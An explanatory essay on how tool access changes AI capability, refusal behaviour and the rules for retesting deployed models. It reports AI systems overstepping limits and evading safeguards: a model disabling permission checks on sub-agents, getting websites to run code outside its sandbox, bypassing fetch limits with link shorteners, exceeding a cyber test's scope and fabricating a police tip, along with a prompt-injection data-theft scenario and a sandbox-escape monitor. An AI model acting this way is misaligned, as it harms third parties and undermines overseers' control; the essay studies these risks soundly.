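When Anthropic launched computer use in October 2024, it described the feature as mainly a way for Claude to apply its existing cognitive skills, not a fundamental increase in them. On this view, computer use is an affordance that adds little capability. Anthropic therefore worried mainly about present-day harms such as prompt injection. It expected its focus to change, because computer use might worsen the risks of a later model that was already dangerous without it. It preferred to introduce the feature early and deal with the problems while the stakes were lower.

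A model's absolute capabilities already include whatever it could do with any tool, so it is more useful to compare what the same model achieves with and without a tool. Computer use complicates this comparison because Anthropic trained Claude to operate a screen. Cleaner tests keep the weights fixed and change only the tools.

### Scores with and without tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes five comparisons of this kind. Fable and Mythos have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

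| Test | Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in dozens of subjects | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| ArXivMath | Solve problems from recent mathematics papers | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions about long documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Chartography | Read specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Write code that reproduces a machine part from pictures | 0.437 | 0.843 |

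Tools made little difference on the exam, the mathematics or the documents. For the exam, Claude could search the web, open pages and run code, but a quick search should not answer the exam's questions. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam.

Claude's Chartography score doubled when it had tools. It received the same picture of each chart with and without them, so the tools provided no new information about the chart. They let Claude crop the image and write programs to analyse it in a closed-off environment.

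BenchCAD scores how well the part Claude designs overlaps with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. Here too the score nearly doubled, and Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to tools that let the model check its intermediate results visually.

These results fit Anthropic's 2024 description, since Claude already knew how to write image-analysis code. They also show how much a model can gain from applying its existing skills. A tester who gave Fable 5.1 no tools would have concluded that it misreads most specialised charts, but it read about six in seven correctly when it had an ordinary programming environment.

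A test without tools can rank models in the wrong order. On BenchCAD, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored about the same without tools (0.376 and 0.366), but with tools Opus 5 scored 0.821 and Fable 5 scored 0.675.

All five tests measure useful work, and tools may affect performance on dangerous tasks differently. The gains also vary so much from task to task that a small gain on an exam is weak evidence of how much the same tools would help with chemistry or hacking.

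### Tools expressed as training compute

Benchmarks use different scales, so it is hard to compare a tool that adds ten points on one test with a tool that adds five on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It measures how much more computing power developers would need in training to get the same improvement.

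Let P(C) be the score of a model trained with an amount of computing power C, and P⁺(C) the score of the same model after an enhancement. The gain is the number g for which

P(g × C) = P⁺(C)

If g is 5, the enhanced model does as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the computing power.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for five types of enhancement: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. Most of the enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning, where it was needed, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They warned that enhancements would be hard to govern because many people and companies could enhance a frontier model.

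Those figures cover all five types, so they are not estimates for tools alone. They also include cases where the weights changed, since one of the review's examples of tool use is fine-tuning a system to use a web browser. Some tools also have no equivalent in training. A model trained last year could look up this morning's train delays, but no amount of computing power used in its training could have taught it about them.

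Calculating g for the 2026 scores would require knowing how each score rises with training. In a rougher comparison on two tests, giving Fable 5 tools raised scores more than replacing it with its successor. On Chartography without tools, the new model scored 6 points higher than Fable 5, whereas giving Fable 5 tools added 47.6 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the new model added 3.1 points and tools added 6.

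### Refusal in chat and in action

Safety tests also measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and tools can affect its refusals without changing its weights. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful requests under several conditions. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with the functions needed to carry them out.

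In the first condition, the model had no tools and replied in ordinary text. The researchers then added instructions that encouraged tool use, but still no tools. Next they showed the model the relevant tools and told it to reply in conversation. Finally, they told it to carry out the request with the tools. The table gives the share of requests that five of the eight models refused:

| Model | Chat, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in conversation | Told to act with tools |
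|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Refusal rates fell in all eight models from chat to action, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Instructions encouraging tool use had little effect by themselves, but making the tools visible was enough to lower refusal in every model. A tool's description is text in the model's input, so connecting a tool can change behavior before the model calls any tool.

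Rodríguez and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They could tell from these whether a request was harmful, with or without tools. With tools, the models apparently still detected harm but refused only when it was more severe. An automated attack also overcame refusals more easily when the models had tools.

The researchers used another model to judge the chat replies, but in the tool conditions they used a program that checked for calls to the relevant functions. A model that tried to comply but called the wrong function could have counted as refusing, in which case the real drop would be larger. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before acting.

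Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at requests that a model had refused in chat and measured how often a matching request led to an unsafe tool call:

(refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

One study tested five open-weight models on 384 sets of matched harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. The models had simulated tools for tasks such as making a wire transfer, retrieving a patient's record or changing a student's grade. A program applied 20 fixed rules to decide whether a call was unsafe, for instance because it lacked a required approval. Qwen3-14B did worst, making unsafe calls for about 150 (51.9%) of the roughly 289 requests it refused in chat. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 9.8%.

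Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. A model that rarely uses tools can look safe in a test like this without being any better at recognising what it should refuse.

The wording may account for some of the gap. Gupta and colleagues adapted each request to its setting and named particular tools in the versions for models that had them, so their comparison is less controlled than one that keeps the request unchanged. But even with different requests and scoring, both experiments found that a refusal in chat often did not carry over to action.

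The scaffold's standing instructions also affected how often models made unsafe calls. With explicit safety reminders, the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B. For Mistral-7B it barely changed, from 25% to 23%, and instructions that encouraged tool use raised it to 49%. Two companies could therefore get quite different behaviour from the same model and tools if their instructions differed.

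Gupta and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by restoring the models' internal signal associated with refusal to its level in chat. This prevented some unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the models from calling any tool. Strengthening the signal enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed harmless tool use or made the output worse.

#### Browser agents and newer models

Refusal rates for browser agents vary widely too. *SafeArena* (2025) tested several agents on harmful web tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58% of the direct requests, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused, even when the language was openly offensive. These rates cover only browser tasks, so they do not show how far refusal had fallen from its level in chat.

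The matched experiments from 2026 used models with at most 70 billion parameters, several of them released in 2024 or 2025. The strongest commercial models may behave differently, though Rodríguez and colleagues cite earlier studies by Kumar and colleagues and by Cartagena and Teixeira that also found weaker refusal in frontier models when they had tools.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show refusals in chat and refusals in agentic tasks changing separately. The model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often. Someone who saw only the chat results would have expected it to behave worse as an agent too. Because the results compare Mythos 5.1 with earlier models, they do not show whether it still refuses less often as an agent than in chat.

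Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. In a chat, a false claim might get a user text that the model should have withheld, whereas an agent that accepts the same claim might change a patient's record.

### Harmless tools that are dangerous together

Everything so far treats tools as one fixed set. Some risks appear only when a user connects two tools that would each be safe alone. Willison, the programmer who built an early tool loop in March 2023, has described three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent, and calls the combination the "lethal trifecta":

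- The agent can read private data.
- The agent reads untrusted content, which an attacker may have written.
- The agent has a way to send data out.

Suppose an agent has one tool that reads a user's private notes and another that fetches web pages. With only the notes tool, the agent sees private data, but strangers cannot send it instructions and it cannot send the data out. With only the web tool, a hostile page could try to steer the agent, but the agent would have no notes to reveal. With both, a prompt injection on a web page could lead the agent to include the notes in a request to an outside site.

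Both tools only read data, and neither needs to be flawed. Their developers may not know of each other. A reviewer who examined either tool alone would have no reason to reject it.

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. Among n tools there are

n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs, which gives 45 for 10 tools and 4,950 for 100. Ten times as many tools produce 110 times as many pairs. If a problem requires three tools, there are 120 possible combinations among 10 tools and 161,700 among 100.

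Testers can't try every combination of tools. Toolathlon, one of the tests Anthropic ran on Fable 5.1, has only 108 tasks, but it gives the model more than 600 tools across 32 applications, which could form about 180,000 pairs. It also measures whether the model completes ordinary work, so a high score is not evidence that every combination is safe.

The counts make the job look harder than it is, though, because most pairs are harmless and Willison's conditions offer a shortcut. Somebody can label each tool according to which of the three conditions it meets. For 100 tools, this takes 300 yes-or-no decisions instead of 4,950 tests. Suppose that among ten tools, two read private data, three others read untrusted content and another two can send data out. They form

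2 × 3 × 2 = 12

dangerous combinations of three. Turning off the two tools that send data removes all twelve, with no need to test any of them.

The labels can be hard to assign. A calendar contains private appointments, but it may also contain invitations from strangers. An email tool that reads and sends messages meets all three conditions by itself. The conditions also cover only data theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files doesn't need it to send anything out.

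Harmful combinations can also involve more than one agent. Stein describes a possible "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at the same time. Each withdrawal might be what its user wanted. Tests of a single agent would be unlikely to reveal such risks, which Stein considers mostly theoretical so far.

### A calculator, a payment tool and a command line

The distinction between capability and affordance works better for some tools than for others.

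A calculator lets a model work out more but gives it almost no new ways to act. Recent models may gain little from one. Mythos 5.1 attempted each of 49 ArXivMath problems four times, and its scores correspond to 179 correct answers out of 196 without tools and 184 with them. If its code only does arithmetic, a calculator adds only the risks that better arithmetic makes possible. But Willison's "calculate" tool from 2023 would run any Python expression.

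A payment tool, by contrast, adds no skill, since a model without it can already write out a recipient and an amount. Once somebody connects the tool, the same kind of text can move money. Anthropic's statement about existing skills fits this case almost perfectly, but the tool can still do serious and irreversible damage. According to Stein, criminals have already manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

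Connecting a model to a payment tool would change little about its results on a test of financial knowledge. It could change how often the model pays the wrong person, because a model that refuses to help with a fraudulent transfer in chat may still make one with a tool. According to Stein, the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency can lead to harmful action.

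Capability and affordance are much harder to separate when a model has a command line, because it can write its own tools. During a task, it can write a calculator, a chart reader or a program that searches thousands of files if it needs one. The large gains on Chartography came from a limited version of this ability. A list of the tools installed at the start of a task may therefore soon be out of date.

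A tool meant for reading can also let a model run programs. While preparing its tests for Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for fetching any web address could get public websites to run code for it, outside its sandbox. A reviewer reading the tool's original description would have seen little sign of this, because the ability to run code came from services elsewhere on the internet. Anthropic then restricted the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results.

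A model with a command line may also be able to change the limits on its own work, which a payment tool doesn't allow unless its developer builds that in. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These and some related workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task.

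A model can write a program that requests a payment, but the bank will reject the request without a valid login. A company's customer records and a user's mailbox are protected in the same way. A model with strong hacking skills might break into some of these systems, but otherwise somebody has to grant it access. If testers have already given a model a good command line and enough time, another data analysis tool will probably add little to what they saw it do. A tool that comes with somebody's login could add a great deal, even if it can only read data.

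## When rules require a new test

Whether a released model must be retested after it gains a new tool depends on what triggers a test under the rules. The trigger could be the amount of training compute, a measured rise in capability, the passage of time or a change in deployment. Connecting a tool changes the deployment but uses no training compute, and it may or may not raise a test score.

Many of these rules began as voluntary company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

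### Triggers in the company frameworks

Of the three largest developers, OpenAI has wording that comes closest to covering a new tool. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Examples include letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding "significant new features". OpenAI doesn't define "significant", and its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

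The change must also have a plausible chance of taking the system over a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI sets these thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that emptied one customer's bank account would cause far less harm than that. A payment tool could therefore matter a great deal to users without requiring a new assessment.

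If a change qualifies, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can call for deeper tests. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic uses elapsed time and measured capability to decide when to reassess its models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. If it releases a model between reports that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. Connecting Claude to a payment service does not release a new model, so an analysis of that change would normally wait for the next Risk Report.

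That wait could be fairly long. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a tool added the day after that date could miss the report. If the next one came out six months later, the wait would be about

1 + 6 = 7 months

The next report would have to include evidence about the models' capabilities and behaviour, but Anthropic doesn't promise to repeat its tests with every tool it has added.

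How two models compare can depend on the tools they are given. In July 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. But Opus 5 was well ahead on BenchCAD with tools, though not without them. One engineering test isn't enough to overturn an overall judgement, but a tester's choice of tools could plausibly decide a close case.

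One of Anthropic's danger thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Giving a system more logins could therefore move it towards this threshold. Anthropic expects the risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. It plans to cover the subject in its Risk Reports, so the threshold adds no separate deadline for a test.

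An older version of the policy came closer to counting tools. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements". Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both would have been enough:

2 × 2 = 4

Post-training enhancements are improvements made after the main training run, and Davidson and colleagues included tool use among them. A calendar connector would not have triggered an assessment by itself, but it could have counted towards the changes accumulated over six months. The current policy, which is based on a complete rewrite from February 2026, contains neither trigger.

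Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google checks for such increases after post-training runs, so connecting a tool without further training would not prompt that check.

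Google and OpenAI try to allow for later tools in their original tests. Google DeepMind tries to test with scaffolding and other additions that resemble what people are likely to build. It also sets "alert thresholds", which should give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds available and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do.

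### The EU Code

The EU AI Act uses training compute to help decide which models face the strictest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

For models already released, the Code relies much more on changes in capability and deployment. Signatories must update a model's safety report, called a Model Report, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code lists access to additional tools as an example of what can change a model's capabilities, and changes in how AI systems integrate the model can also count. Companies may also use affordances to set the points at which they run lighter tests. None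 of the companies' own triggers mentions tools as directly as the Code does.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 account of how it meets the Code and the California law, promises to update the report "as appropriate" after a risk assessment. One example is when the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". "Use" could include what outsiders do with a model, but the part about integrations covers only OpenAI's own systems.

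OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first exception could apply to a payment connector, which adds access more than skill, so a company has to look at integrations separately from test scores.

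### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

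The law leaves much of the meaning of "substantially modified" to the companies. Each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. The law also doesn't prescribe a particular test. Large developers summarise the risk assessments they made under their own frameworks, and Anthropic points out that developers can face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in them.

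A company's choice of which document to designate as its framework therefore matters. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but its wording about "significant new features" is in the *Preparedness Framework*. In the designated document, OpenAI promises to update Model Reports only for models covered by the EU AI Act, and says it "may" run lighter tests when it has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. California's penalties therefore appear to do little to enforce OpenAI's clearest promise about new features.

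New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposed no duty in December 2026. Its amended text follows California's closely, and its trigger will probably work much the same way.

### Four additions to an unchanged model

Suppose a model is already on the market and large enough for all these rules to apply. Its developer adds a calendar, then a payment service, then computer use, all through the scaffold without further training. Separately, an outsider publishes an MCP server that can operate pumps and valves in a factory. The table shows the most likely reading of each rule.

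| Rule | Calendar | Payments | Computer use | Outsider's industrial server | Who would have to run the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No | No | Probably not before the next Risk Report | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | No | Probably not | Probably, if earlier tests did not cover it | Probably not | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | No | Probably not without a new version | No | Google DeepMind |
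| EU Code | Probably not | Possibly | Probably at least a light test | Possibly | The model's provider |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Only if the developer considers it a substantial modification | No | The developer, under its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not | Probably not | Probably as in California | Probably not | The developer, under its own framework |

None of these rules covers the calendar connector, because they all address catastrophes. The connector could expose private appointments to an attacker, which is a real harm but not a catastrophic one.

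It is less clear whether a payment tool requires a new test. OpenAI's biological tests already examine whether a system can work with tools that order materials for a weapon. If the testers gave the model a realistic simulated shop, testing it with a real payment tool should reveal little new. If they didn't, OpenAI would have a stronger reason to test again.

Payments could also cause very large losses through scale. The risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses. If a fault led 10 million agents to misspend $100 each, the total would be

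10,000,000 × $100 = $1 billion

It's unclear whether a regulator would count that as a single incident, but the calculation shows that a payment tool's risk depends partly on how many people connect it.

Computer use is the strongest case for a new assessment because it is a general-purpose tool. It lets a model open programs that the original testers never connected to it, so the old reports may no longer describe the system well. But a developer that tested the model with a full desktop before release could reasonably decide that its reports are still accurate.

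With the industrial server, the model's developer hasn't launched anything and may not know the server exists. An obscure GitHub entry would hardly give the company reasonable grounds to revise its risk assessment, but reports that several water companies had connected the server to working equipment might. OpenAI has also made a looser commitment that could apply here, to watch for new ways of drawing abilities out of models and reassess its tests "as needed". Even then, the company that has to run the test may not have the server or any pumps to test it on.

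### When an outsider builds the system

The company frameworks and the California law place the duty to test on the model's developer. They do not require someone who publishes an MCP server to test any model with it.

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider of a model and the provider of a system. If a firm combines Claude with the industrial server and sells the result to water companies under its own name, Anthropic is still the model provider and the firm is the system provider. The person who wrote the server is neither, as long as they only supply the tool.

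Anthropic must evaluate the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. It must also give firms that build on the model enough documentation to understand what it can do and where it fails. It does not have to test every product those firms make.

The selling firm's duties depend on what its system is for. If it is a safety component in the supply of water, the Act classes it as high-risk. The firm must assess the whole system, including its tools, before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act or gives the system a new purpose. Adding valve control to a system that previously only read sensors would clearly qualify. This requirement for a new assessment depends on a change in how the system is deployed, and it covers ordinary dangers to health and safety as well as catastrophes.

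A water company might instead itself connect the server to a general-purpose assistant. If this gives the assistant a high-risk purpose, the company takes on the system provider's duties. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For cases like this one, the delay could last until as late as December 2027, so a water company may not have to follow them yet in late 2026.

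The server's author may also have duties towards the system provider. A supplier of tools for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical help it needs. The Act exempts tools released under a free and open-source licence, as many MCP servers are. A factory could therefore depend on a server whose author owes it nothing under this part of the Act.

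Adding tools can't turn an outsider into a model provider under the Commission's guidelines, which use a test based on compute. As a general rule, somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider only if

C(modification) > C(original) / 3

where C is training compute. Connecting a tool uses none, so the left side is zero however powerful the tool is.

Adding a tool to an everyday agent often triggers neither set of duties. An assistant that reads a mailbox and makes payments is usually not high-risk under the Act, so the company that sells it has no duty to repeat a high-risk assessment when it adds a tool. The model's provider has to act only if the addition affects systemic risk. Other laws, such as those on data protection and payments, may apply, but they don't require anyone to repeat the model's safety tests.

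### Reasons for leaving small changes out

Anthropic has given the most detailed reason for testing less often. Its first policy set a three-month interval between tests, and Anthropic later found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and said the extra time had improved the results. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (Anthropic, 2026), where elicitation means getting a model to show its full abilities. This is a good argument, because a hurried test can make a model look safer than it is.

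The number of tools makes a universal rule even less practical. In the summer of 2026, nearly 200 servers joined the official MCP registry every day. If each one had required a test of every major model, testers would have spent most of their time on lookup tools that almost nobody installs, and users would have waited longer for the useful ones.

Much of the work would also repeat earlier work. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because existing ones carry over. It ordinarily requires no additional measures for a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model that was below its High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. The Code's exception for a model that will soon have a more capable successor also saves effort, although customers may keep using the older model with new tools.

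Rules also burden small companies. Anthropic has argued that transparency rules should apply only to established frontier developers, so that start-ups whose models pose little catastrophic risk don't have to bear the cost. Such rules would also exempt a start-up that builds a powerful agent on somebody else's model.

These exemptions give companies a lot of discretion, because the company that wants to launch a feature usually decides whether it counts as a small change. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement and having limited external accountability. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

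Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the public version omits important information and the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company determined in November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Yet according to its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether the requirement already applies to Anthropic's next report.

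## Does the growth of tools outrun safety testing?

Under the rules of late 2026, a model's developer mostly decides for itself whether a new tool calls for a new test. How much that matters depends on how far the old results still apply once the tools have changed. The case for thinking that they stop applying runs as follows:

1. A test result holds for the configuration tested, meaning one version of a model with one set of tools and permissions.
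2. After release, the configuration changes.
3. Many of the changes come from people who run no safety evaluation.
4. A wider action space can turn the same error or misuse into greater harm, some of it irreversible.

Therefore, the verdict that a developer gives at release does not cover the system people later use.

The conclusion follows if results hold only for the tested configuration and that configuration changes, even without the other two claims. The claim about outsiders explains why nobody repeats the test, and the claim about action space explains why not retesting could be serious.

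*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* and *Safety Under Scaffolding* both dispute that safety results from one set-up carry over to another. Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine whole systems. Staufer and colleagues found that few companies publish safety tests of the agents they build. Stein focuses on the range of actions open to a model, and wants governments to oversee the tools models use as well as what they write.

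A verdict that no longer covers a system can still be right about it, so the conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Suppose a developer finds that its model would give little help to someone building a weapon, and a customer then connects the model to a payment service. The finding is probably still true. But if nobody tested whether the model asks before spending money, the release verdict provides no information about that. The four premises do not establish the much stronger claim that granting a model access later could lead to a catastrophe.

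### Testing with stronger tools than users have

One test with strong tools can cover many weaker ones. If a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack with a command line and internet access, thousands of narrow tools that it could have written for itself would not change the result. Let T be the tools in the test and U the tools in later use. If the model can use T to do everything that U allows, then

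failure with T ⇒ failure with U

Developers have tested models with tools for some time. Anthropic included computer use and coding agents in its safety tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute went further in 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. A model that failed under those conditions would probably also fail with an ordinary customer's tools.

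This objection is good when the question is what a model can do, provided the testers get it to do its best. It is less convincing about access, since a command line doesn't come with a hospital's patient records or the controls of a water pump. It is weakest on behaviour, because a model that never deletes the wrong file in a coding test might still pay the wrong supplier when given a payment tool, and the mere presence of some tools can make a model refuse less often.

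Strong tools also make the tests riskier. In nine of the institute's 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute's cyber tests included internet access as standard at the time, but no longer do. In October 2026, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Personal agents such as Dots and Muse work on the live web, so some testers may now give a model less access than its customers do. In this respect, the objection was stronger a year earlier.

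Testers can replace real websites with simulated ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, but they then have to assume that a model behaves in a simulation as it would outside. Anthropic's study of earlier incidents in its cybersecurity tests provides a little evidence for this, from a single transcript. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and took offensive actions anyway. A simulated test would therefore have given an accurate warning of this behaviour. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists one limitation of its assessment as the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

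### Which changes matter

Configurations clearly change after release. About a fifth of the servers in the official MCP registry had changed their description, packages or address by August 2026. The importance of these changes is more debatable, since most new tools are small and some changes make a system safer. For example, the safeguards that Anthropic added to Claude for Chrome roughly halved the success rate of prompt injection attacks in its first tests, so an assessment made before they were added would have overstated the risk.

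Stein identifies five shifts in tools that enlarge the action space and amplify risk:

- from tools that read to tools that act
- from constrained environments to unconstrained ones
- from low-stakes work to high-stakes work
- from small-scale use to use across many kinds of work and many countries
- from tools that people wrote to tools that AI wrote

A new train timetable scores low on most of these, while a browser tool with access to a company's bank account would score high on at least three. Any addition takes a system outside the tested configuration, but only some give much reason to doubt the old verdict, and someone could identify those without testing everything. A verdict can also become less reliable without any new tool. If a hundred times as many people connect the same payment service, a common error has much larger consequences.

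New models arrive every few months with fresh tests, but people keep using the old ones, so a safety verdict has to last beyond the next release. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and was still using it to carry out tasks on live websites in July 2026, when several stronger Claude models were available. Older models are usually cheaper, which gives businesses a reason to keep them and connect new tools to them. They are also usually less capable, so the models with the oldest verdicts tend not to be the most dangerous.

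### Outsiders' tools and the developer's control

Official servers account for more than half of MCP downloads, so hobbyists' untested code makes up a smaller share of use than of the servers listed. This reduces the risk of malicious or badly written tools but does much less to close the gap in testing, because most official servers are still third-party tools to the model's developer.

A better objection is that the model's developer doesn't need to know about every tool. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor its tool calls and their results, even if the tool comes from an MCP server whose author ran no safety evaluation. The developer can then refuse to continue, suspend an account or remove a connector.

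Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor of this kind, a classifier that looks for attempts to aggressively probe a testing environment or escape from it, and for cases where a model unexpectedly gets internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This improves on reading logs afterwards, and it doesn't require a list of approved tools.

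But Anthropic built that classifier for test environments, where it controls the whole loop. In a customer's application, the customer runs the tool calls. Neither company can observe harm that occurs inside a third party's code, as when the unofficial Postmark server copied its users' emails. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor it or withdraw access.

Anthropic makes fairly modest claims about monitoring and its other protections. In its August report, it considers several ways that misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend, could lead to catastrophe. It judges catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely than from its own internal use. But it rates its protections as only "somewhat likely" to mitigate such harm from customers' use, compared with "likely" for several internal routes.

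Withdrawing an agent's access is also less effective when the damage is hard to reverse. After cutting off an agent, a company can delete the wrong appointments it added to a calendar, but may be unable to recover cryptocurrency it transferred to a stranger.

### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of things that Claude had done on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

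- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool with which it fetched web pages

Some of these cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

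The false police tip shows how an ordinary mistake can become more serious when a model can use a browser. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submission, which began "I may have information regarding this case". The model then said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website had not given one.

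With access to the form, the model put a false statement into a police force's records. In a chat window, the same text would have been a few invented sentences that a person could ignore, and a pre-release test that looked only at text might have recorded it as a minor fabrication.

The tip did no known damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

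The case is limited evidence for the argument about tools. Anthropic itself gave the model access to the live web, so no outsider had added a tool without the company's knowledge. It also happened in an automated test where the model was asked to make up tasks for random pages, which few users would request. Still, the model had been on the market for nine months, and the case illustrates how the same sort of mistake can have larger effects when a model can act.

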